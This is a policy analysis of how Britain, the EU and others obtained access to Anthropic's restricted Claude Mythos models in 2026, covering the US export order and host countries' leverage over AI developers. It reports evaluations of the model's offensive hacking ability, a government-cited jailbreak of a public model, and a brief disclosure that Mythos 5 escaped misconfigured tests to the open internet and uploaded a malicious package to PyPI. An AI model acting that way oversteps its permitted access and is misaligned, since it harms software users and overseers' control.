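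## Claude Mythos: foreign access to a restricted American model in 2026

A threat to block a product works only if the company wants to sell it. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public anywhere. Other governments wanted to examine it because it could break into the kind of computer systems their countries relied on. They could have threatened to block Anthropic's other models, but that would have punished local customers over a model they could not buy.

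### Admission by invitation

Anthropic claimed that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Software owners can use a list of such flaws to make repairs, but criminals can use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave Claude Mythos to selected companies, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could make repairs as soon as possible.

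CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) names Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among the members of the Mythos preview programme. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, had the preview, and that it had found thousands of vulnerabilities. NATO also joined, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

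Anthropic chose the members and did not have to explain its choices to the governments it left out. Those governments could not check whether the model was as dangerous as the company claimed, and CMS expected sceptics to dismiss the warnings as publicity. Checking the claims required independent testing, and Britain was among the first countries outside the United States to get the chance.

### What Britain's institute could see

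Britain set up its AI Security Institute after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023. Under voluntary agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give the institute models before release, according to Sandle, a reporter who interviewed the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, last summer. Narayan said the arrangement covered almost every frontier model.

The AI Security Institute says it also agreed with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, on 2 April 2024 to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had its own agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

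The two institutes' agreement resembles a memorandum between financial supervisors, except that neither body can legally demand what it promises to share. The voluntary system still worked well for Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

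The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

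The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected systems once given network access, but it could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. This finding is more useful to governments than the company's warnings or the sceptics' doubts because officials can use it to decide which organisations to worry about first.

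The results were soon out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three to six successes on the 32-step attack could partly be luck. The success at Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, and it came about a month after the first announcement. A government given access to a model only once would have had outdated information within weeks.

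The institute also tests the safeguards meant to stop customers misusing a model. In June Anthropic said that the institute, the US government and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to get round the safeguards on its next public model. Such testing lets a developer fix weaknesses before releasing a model to the public.

But the institute cannot demand a model, order a developer to fix anything, delay a release or fine a company that refuses to cooperate. Even Parliament struggles to find out which companies cooperate. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a January question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing. This discretion probably makes companies more willing to take part, but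 it also means that a company could stop sending its models and Parliament might not notice.

### Brussels negotiates

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no access to Mythos when Britain published its first results. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the European Commission in May. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, saying it had received the invitation at short notice.

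OpenAI, by contrast, offered the European Commission access to its new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's side of the talks, made the offer in writing and said the aim was to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to offer access, since Anthropic was under criticism and the Commission was about to gain enforcement powers over both companies.

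Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic then invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing and become the first EU agency with access.

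The two sides still had to agree on terms. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who said that the EU first had to set up a framework for "secure access". An account on a model that can find unknown flaws is worth stealing, as is any list of flaws it produces, so ENISA had to show that it could protect both. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model.

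In early June the Commission could only negotiate for access, because its power to demand access to models under the AI Act would not begin until 2 August.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that restricted its answers on sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had similar technical foundations but went only to trusted partners.

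On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

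The department used its power over exports. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the justification as concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to American national security. The phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department restrict such technologies. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as exporting it to that person's country, which is why the order covered Anthropic's staff.

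*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls the order the first export control on specific AI models. Washington had previously used export controls on AI mostly to restrict chip sales. People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so the department was treating use of a service as an export.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed a much softer executive order. Hogue-Spears's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* explains that the order told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before release. It did not authorise compulsory licensing. The compulsion came from existing export law, so no new AI statute was needed.

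Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need ways to identify their users. Such checks would spare American customers another shutdown, but they could leave foreign customers worse off. The June order also cut off American firms, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. If developers could cut off only foreigners, the next order might last longer.

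Some foreign and American organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview because the order named only the two new models. Dragos, an industrial security company, and Cisco, which makes network equipment, told reporters that they could still use it. Constantin observes that access depended on the wording of the export rule, not on merit. ENISA lost the access that Anthropic had promised it less than two weeks before the order, probably before it had started using the model.

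The EU can give banks years to leave a London clearing house, but the Commerce Department gave Anthropic's customers no time at all.

### The two accounts

*Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the government said it was responding to a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Two days after the order, a senior official also blamed Anthropic's reaction when the government raised its concerns about Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

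Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials had described the problem only verbally. The company believed the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

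The company also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It admitted that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release in the industry. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

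Anthropic's account is more specific and includes claims an outsider could test, such as the one about GPT-5.5. But it comes from the company whose product the government had just stopped, and it does not address the official's complaint about how Anthropic behaved when officials first raised the problem. The outcome fits either version. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access. The government may have wanted a safer model, more information about future ones, or both.

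Britain had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Anthropic cited that work in its defence, but British users still received no exemption. A foreign institute can know as much about a model as anyone outside the company and still have no part in the decision made by the developer's home government.

### The staged return

Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 came back first, for approved American organisations, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

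Ordinary users abroad thus regained access to the public model, while foreign institutions that wanted Mythos 5 were still waiting. Large British banks were among them, according to the Chinese report on the Treasury's AI plan in July. The banks needed to find the flaws in their systems before attackers did, but they depended on an invitation from a foreign company that also had to satisfy its own government. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also went without access for months, so even authorities in the developer's home country were not guaranteed it.

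The US government was meanwhile playing a larger role in deciding who got the most capable models. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first give its new model to only a few customers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI released the model, GPT-5.6, widely on 9 July after more testing. Hogue-Spears quotes a White House official who said that "no such permission is required or granted".

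In August CNBC reported that new partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed the US government's approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called participation voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed. If the sources were right, a foreign bank or regulator had to persuade both the developer and the US government, and could not appeal if either refused.

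### How allies reacted

In Europe, the June order revived a debate about dependence on American AI and the danger of an American "kill switch", according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote within a week that Europe had six months to regulate the AI it was not building. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argued that AI scanning helps defenders repair their systems much faster, but only if they can count on continued access to the tools.

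Switching to a Chinese supplier would not remove the danger of losing access. Hogue-Spears reports that in July China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. China could stop companies from publishing the weights of future models, though it could not take back weights that people abroad had already downloaded.

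European and British officials mostly responded by trying to secure their own access. The Commission kept negotiating access for ENISA. On 10 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

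More than three months had passed since the meeting in San Francisco, and five since Anthropic announced Mythos. The export controls account for only 18 days of that delay, although restricting access to approved American organisations must have lengthened it. The rest of the time went on bargaining over the scope and terms of access. ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not have Mythos 5.1, the newer version that Anthropic released on 1 September. Neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency received, and different safeguards could change the model's results.

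ENISA's access seems unlikely to have been an early use of the AI Act, although some reports treated it as one. Anthropic had offered access two months before the Commission could enforce the Act against developers, and Regnier spoke of cooperation. The new powers may still have helped, since from 2 August the Commission could have started a formal procedure if the talks had failed. The Commission has not said whether the powers made a difference.

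The access was immediately useful because ENISA could now study Mythos 5 for itself. The day before Regnier's statement, Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library that programmers around the world use.

### Washington tests first

Britain had been ahead of the EU all year but fell behind in the same month. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain why. The Cabinet Office avoided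 criticising the company and pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September.

A wider restriction followed. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government had done the same with every new frontier model.

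On this account, Washington wanted to test first and did not mean to exclude Britain permanently. But if the American review finishes only after a model is on sale, British testers cannot warn the developer of a weakness before release, and British defenders lose the time they would have had to prepare.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Butcher (2026) summarises the report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. It describes the earlier restriction as an order and gives it as the reason for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, whereas Politico described a request concerning models released three weeks later. Either the White House had intervened earlier than Politico knew, or the later report merged two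 events. Anthropic has not clarified which is correct.

That same weekend, Narayan was preparing a speech saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. So Britain got its access back without promising to be quiet about regulation, at least in public. But a minister had to ask for it, and the White House could withdraw access again without breaking any law or binding agreement.

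### Expertise and legal power

For most of 2026, Britain had more access to frontier AI models than the EU did, even though it had no power to demand them. The table compares four of the models.

| Model and release | AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, selected partners | Tested it and published results in April and May | No access when the institute published |
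| Mythos 5, June, selected partners | Published a report on its unsanctioned behaviour | Access confirmed on 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September, selected partners | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September, public | Tested it before release | Access within about a week of release |

Expertise most likely explains Britain's early lead. The institute has measured AI hacking since 2023 and had its simulated networks ready when Mythos arrived. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says that it has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. A developer that sends it a model gets skilled testing at no charge, and can tell customers and governments that an independent body has examined the product. Anthropic therefore had a reason unrelated to British law to want the institute involved.

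The comparison is imperfect. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may have made its institute easier to trust, and testing frontier models is only a small part of ENISA's job. OpenAI gave ENISA access quickly, so the agency's security arrangements cannot have been an obstacle for every developer. But GPT-6 Astra was already public by then, and a model that only approved partners may use is harder to hand over.

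Britain's expertise did not protect its access once Washington intervened. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "is unserious". The White House restored British access in October, evidently seeing little harm in it. That counts against the strongest version of his claim but fits his larger point that Washington decides who gets access.

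Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. Such a law would deal with a developer that simply preferred not to take part. Britain could bar the company from selling a model there until the institute had examined it, and most companies would probably comply to keep their customers.

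The law would do much less against an order like the one in June. A British statute cannot release an American company from American export controls, so the company would have to leave the British market or break American law. The law would also do nothing about a model like Mythos, which the developer offers only to partners it has chosen. The EU has the same difficulty, since fining Anthropic for withholding a model would punish it for obeying the Commerce Department.

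Officials can at least have their testers ready when access is available. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for regular access to advanced models. With the EU's Joint Research Centre, they are also building a secure platform for testing these models, due by the end of 2026. ENISA spent the summer agreeing how to hold one model safely. Once the platform is in place, it should not have to repeat those talks for each new release.

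## What a host country can withhold, and what it risks

Britain and the EU got to test Claude Mythos mostly by persuading Anthropic that their testers were useful and could keep the model secure. A host country that wants more than a company is willing to give must be able to withhold something the company values, usually access to customers. The accounts Anthropic published for its share sale allow a rough estimate of what one country's customers are worth.

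### What Anthropic earns abroad

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025 (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). About a third of the 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese wire item (东方财富网, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). An amended filing a week later reported revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

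Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Its growth also slowed that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Companies selling shares have to disclose the risks to their business, and Anthropic includes government action among its own. It warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company expects such actions could reduce its revenue and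 disrupt its business. The company also fears that stricter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated places grow faster, according to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*. Lawyers write these disclosures to protect the company from lawsuits, so the disclosures show which risks it recognises but not how likely it thinks those risks are.

### When leaving is cheaper than staying

A company gains by leaving a market when P < C + q × F, where P is its yearly profit there, C is the yearly cost of compliance, F is the largest possible fine, and q is the chance of receiving that fine in any one year. Even a careful company runs some risk of a fine, because it may read a new law differently from the regulator.

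For Anthropic, the figures are roughly these:

- Worldwide revenue is $68 billion a year, which is four times the third-quarter figure.
- A third of it comes from outside the United States, assuming the 2025 share still holds.
- The EU supplies 40 per cent of that foreign revenue, or $9 billion, and a mid-sized country supplies 3 per cent, or $680 million. Both shares are assumptions.
- The profit margin is 10 per cent in the low case, which is the adjusted margin Anthropic reports before share-based pay. In the high case it is 40 per cent, which is an assumption.
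- Compliance costs $100 million a year in the EU and $30 million in the mid-sized country, which has rules of its own. Both are assumptions.
- The largest fine is $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent of 2026 revenue, assuming that the fourth quarter matches the third and that the mid-sized country copies the EU's formula.

The high margin, 40 per cent, is probably the better guide to what a company would lose by leaving Europe. The company would still have to pay for training its next model, so it would save only the cost of serving Europeans. Computing took 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter, and fees to the cloud companies that resell its models took about 8 per cent in 2025. That leaves 44 per cent, and I have used 40 to allow a little for sales and support.

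| | EU | Mid-sized country |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit at a 10% margin | $900 million | $68 million |
| Yearly profit at a 40% margin | $3.6 billion | $270 million |
| Yearly cost of compliance | $100 million | $30 million |
| Largest fine | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Leaving is cheaper, at a 10% margin, if the yearly chance of that fine exceeds | 53% | 2.5% |
| Leaving is cheaper, at a 40% margin, if that chance exceeds | never | 16% |

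At the low margin, leaving the EU would make sense for Anthropic only if it expected the maximum fine more often than every other year. At the high margin, it could pay the maximum every year and still have $2 billion left. A fine alone might therefore not make it obey either. An order to withdraw its models would, because that would cost it the whole $3.6 billion.

The mid-sized country is in a weaker position than its laws suggest. At the low margin, a one-in-40 chance of the maximum fine is enough to make leaving cheaper for Anthropic than staying, and at the high margin a one-in-six chance is enough. A country this size would do better with a fine tied to local revenue. At 10 per cent, the fine would be $68 million, and even at the low margin Anthropic would stay unless it expected to be fined in more than half of all years.

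Several things could shift these numbers. Anthropic was so short of computing power in the third quarter that it rented some at well above its usual price. Leaving a small market would have freed machines, which would have saved it money or let it serve customers elsewhere. That will change if demand falls behind its purchase commitments, which are mostly for computing and now total about $895 billion. The EU bases its fines on the previous year's turnover, so a fine imposed before the end of 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, a tenth of the 2027 maximum.

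The company could also afford to leave the country. It had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not easily overrule a decision to leave. But a company that left one country would worry that other countries might adopt the same rule and that competitors might take its customers permanently.

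For a developer that gives its weights away and sells little in the host country, P is close to zero, so it loses little from a fine or exclusion. This is one reason DeepSeek could disregard the Italian regulator.

### What companies do when they dislike the rules

Few companies have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

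Companies much more often delay a release. Google released its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator complained that it had received too little information. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features from European iPhones because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors, and the features arrived the next spring. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024, when the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts, and launched a reduced version in March 2025.

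Meta went further with its open-weight models. From September 2024, its licence for Llama models that handle images did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use them directly, though they could still use products that other firms built with the models. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation. Anyone in Europe could still have found a copy, but lawyers at a company such as a bank would not have let it use one without a licence.

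In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but neither company left the European market over it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many of these delays the rules caused. A company may also delay a launch because it is short of computing power or still translating the product, and it has an interest in blaming regulators. But the regulators did obtain concessions in most cases. Google gave the Irish authority more information, and Meta let Europeans object to the use of their posts.

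Companies have been less accommodating to smaller countries. When Australia planned to make platforms pay for news, Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021, until the government softened the law. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada and was still blocking it two years later. News earned Meta little, so dropping it cost less than paying for it. An AI developer would probably respond to a mid-sized country's rules in the same way, by withdrawing the regulated feature and keeping the rest of its business there.

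### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes apply a host's rules worldwide even when no one requires them to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect, and in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she lists five conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules, and the will to make those rules strict. The rules must also protect a group that cannot move away, such as consumers, rather than investors, who can take their money elsewhere. The company must also find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for the strict market.

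Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tested these conditions on the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They thought the effect was likely for parts of the law, especially among large American technology companies selling what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Much depended on how early in development a company would have to create a separate European version. This is very expensive if a rule changes how a model is trained, because the company has to train twice, but it costs almost nothing if the rule only changes a label or a setting that can be adjusted at the last moment.

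Their distinction has held up better than their forecast about high-risk systems. Apple and Meta split their products late and cheaply, with a regional setting and a licence clause. Duties that concern training and testing are harder to split, because the model a developer evaluates for the EU is the same one it sells in Texas. A developer that signed the code has to write a safety framework for its strongest models, and it has little reason to keep a second one for other markets. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also requires large developers to publish such a framework, so the EU deserves only part of the credit for this practice.

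The EU has become less willing to be strict. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, before they had begun to apply. But it left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged and began enforcing them on time. The AI Office's safety unit is also small, which limits enforcement. The effect therefore looks strongest for documents and tests that a developer produces once, and weak for anything that users see.

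### Machines, contracts and staff

Some host countries can withhold more than access to customers, most obviously data centres. A cloud company cannot move a data centre once it is built, and the host controls its planning permission, its electricity and the people who run it. The host could order the operator to switch off a model served there, but the developer could still serve most users from another country, and the order would make future investors wary. The threat of such an order is better suited to getting records from the operator than to changing how a developer in California works.

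The Netherlands has the best-known leverage over the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, including those that train frontier models. German firms supply its mirrors and lasers, Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory used beside the processor. In theory, these countries together could stop the growth of American AI.

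A Dutch ban on exporting ASML's chipmaking machines would be slow to affect AI developers abroad. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, so a ban would first hurt TSMC and ASML itself, and machines already installed would keep printing chips. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work faster but do the same damage. ASML also makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, which gives the United States some legal control over their export. So far the Dutch government has used its control over the machines mainly to keep them out of China, as the United States wanted.

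A smaller Dutch case shows how such a move can backfire. On 30 September 2025 the government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips. The Dutch minister suspended the order seven weeks after issuing it.

Public contracts are gentler and easier to use. A ministry that buys a model can require the developer to allow testing, give advance notice of changes and report incidents, and a company that signs has agreed to be bound under local law. But a government that buys a few million dollars' worth of tokens will get the standard terms. Hacker and colleagues suggest that states could pool their demand to gain negotiating power, though they doubt whether the investment would pay off. The contract also covers only what the ministry uses,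 so the ministry would not learn how the developer handles unreleased models.

A regulator can question a developer's local staff. Britain is unusually well placed to do this because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and many of the people who build Gemini work there. Most other host countries have only sales and policy offices. Governments can also abuse their power over local staff. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed an app made by the Russian opposition after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. Companies that fear such treatment keep their staff out of a country, which leaves its regulator with no one there to question or pressure.

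### Several hosts at once

Fifteen countries the size of the one in the table would together be worth about $10 billion a year to Anthropic, slightly more than the EU. If they shared a single rulebook, the developer would pay for compliance only once, and they could threaten it with a substantial loss. They would also have to share a single maximum fine, because fifteen separate ones would recreate the mid-sized country's problem in each of them.

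The closest thing to a test of this came in January 2026, when people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation. Within days X, the social network that carries Grok, announced that it would stop Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for users everywhere. Reporters still found ways round the limit. California's attorney general had also opened an inquiry, so the change can't be credited to foreign regulators alone. Those regulators acted in the same week with little coordination.

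Hacker and colleagues recommend building a longer-term coalition through the bodies that write technical standards. The AI Act presumes that companies following recognised European standards meet its requirements, so anyone who influences those standards also influences what the law means in practice. Many standards bodies give each national member one vote and their debates are technical, so they suit a small country with a few good engineers. But standards take years to write, and large companies can afford to send more experts to the meetings than most governments can.

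### What the home country can do in return

A host that presses an American company may face retaliation from the American government. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that burden American companies. On 27 June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

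In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to limit exports of American chips to them. That December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change its policies. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's online platform rules, from entering the United States.

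The EU has conceded less than Canada did. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and Elon Musk's X €120 million in December, and its powers over AI developers took effect on schedule in August 2026. Its larger market also helps it resist pressure, because a trade war with Europe would hurt American exporters more than one with Canada. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court made it harder to impose tariffs suddenly, ruling that the emergency law used for many of them did not authorise tariffs. Other trade statutes still allow them after an investigation.

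Losing access to chips is the more serious threat, because almost every country buys them from American companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule on sales to data centres abroad that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026. The rule tightens controls on exports to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for advanced AI chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass them on. Sellers with pending deals have 90 days to obtain a licence.

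The department says the rule is meant to stop smuggling, and it does not punish anyone for regulating AI. But officials can delay a licence, and none of the five governments can appeal if they do. The department made the rule without the usual public consultation, under the same 2018 law it had used against Anthropic's models in June. Brazil has reason to worry, because in July 2025 Trump cited its court orders against American social networks when he threatened it with a 50 per cent tariff.

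The rule also weakens one of the sources of leverage described above. A country that wants data centres on its soil, partly so that it can regulate what runs there, needs American chips for them. The more data centres it builds, the more it has to lose if the United States stops granting export licences.

A host country that presses a developer also risks harm at home, because the developer may withdraw. Local firms would be the first to lose its models, which banks may have built into their most important systems. The harm would be greatest in cybersecurity, because attackers in other countries would still have the models that local defenders had lost.

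### The case that deployer states are stronger than they think

Hacker and colleagues base their case for deployer states on the many local firms that compete to build on foreign models. No single one of these firms can wear a regulator down or outbid it for every good engineer. The firms also have reasons to want rules for the developers that supply them, since safer models and shared liability would save them money. They can enforce some of those rules themselves by suing.

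The argument assumes that the market for AI products stays open, and the paper makes preventing concentration a regulator's first priority. Anthropic's accounts give some reason to worry about concentration. In 2025, 47 per cent of its revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11 per cent in 2023, and two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Even if a small software firm in Lisbon has a hundred competitors, it may still buy its model through one of three American clouds.

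The best evidence for the other side is in the same accounts, where Anthropic concedes that most of its large customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. If a host told its hospitals, ministries and utilities to buy only independently tested models, an unwilling developer would lose money within weeks, without a fine, a foreign court or an inspector in San Francisco. Hacker and colleagues, however, think only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce digital rules abroad on their own.

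Such a purchasing rule works only if another acceptable model is on sale. If every hospital in a country already depends on one developer, that developer would know that the health minister had to choose between exempting it and switching off the hospitals' software.

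## Which of these tools could work for frontier AI

If a host country told its hospitals to buy only tested models, it would need someone to test them, and few countries can do that alone. Financial regulators with the same problem usually rely on a foreign supervisor and add their own conditions. Their tools differ in how much cooperation they require from the foreign government and company, and in what the host country can do if either refuses.

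| Tool and case | What it needs from the home state | What it needs from the provider | What follows a refusal | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence and light recognition (Indian clearing houses) | Equivalent binding rules, effective supervision, a cooperation agreement | An application and routine information | The host's banks have to leave | Stalled for almost four years, then resumed without inspections |
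| Recognition with direct supervision (LCH) | The same, plus agreement to inspections | Signed consent, a legal opinion, fees | Loss of recognition, after up to three years | LCH signed, and the EU renewed its access each time |
| Location policy (European Central Bank, 2011) | Nothing | Moving the company and its management | Exclusion from the market | A court annulled it |
| Duty to keep a second supplier (active accounts) | Nothing | Nothing | Penalties for the host's own firms | Firms opened accounts, but many stayed unused |
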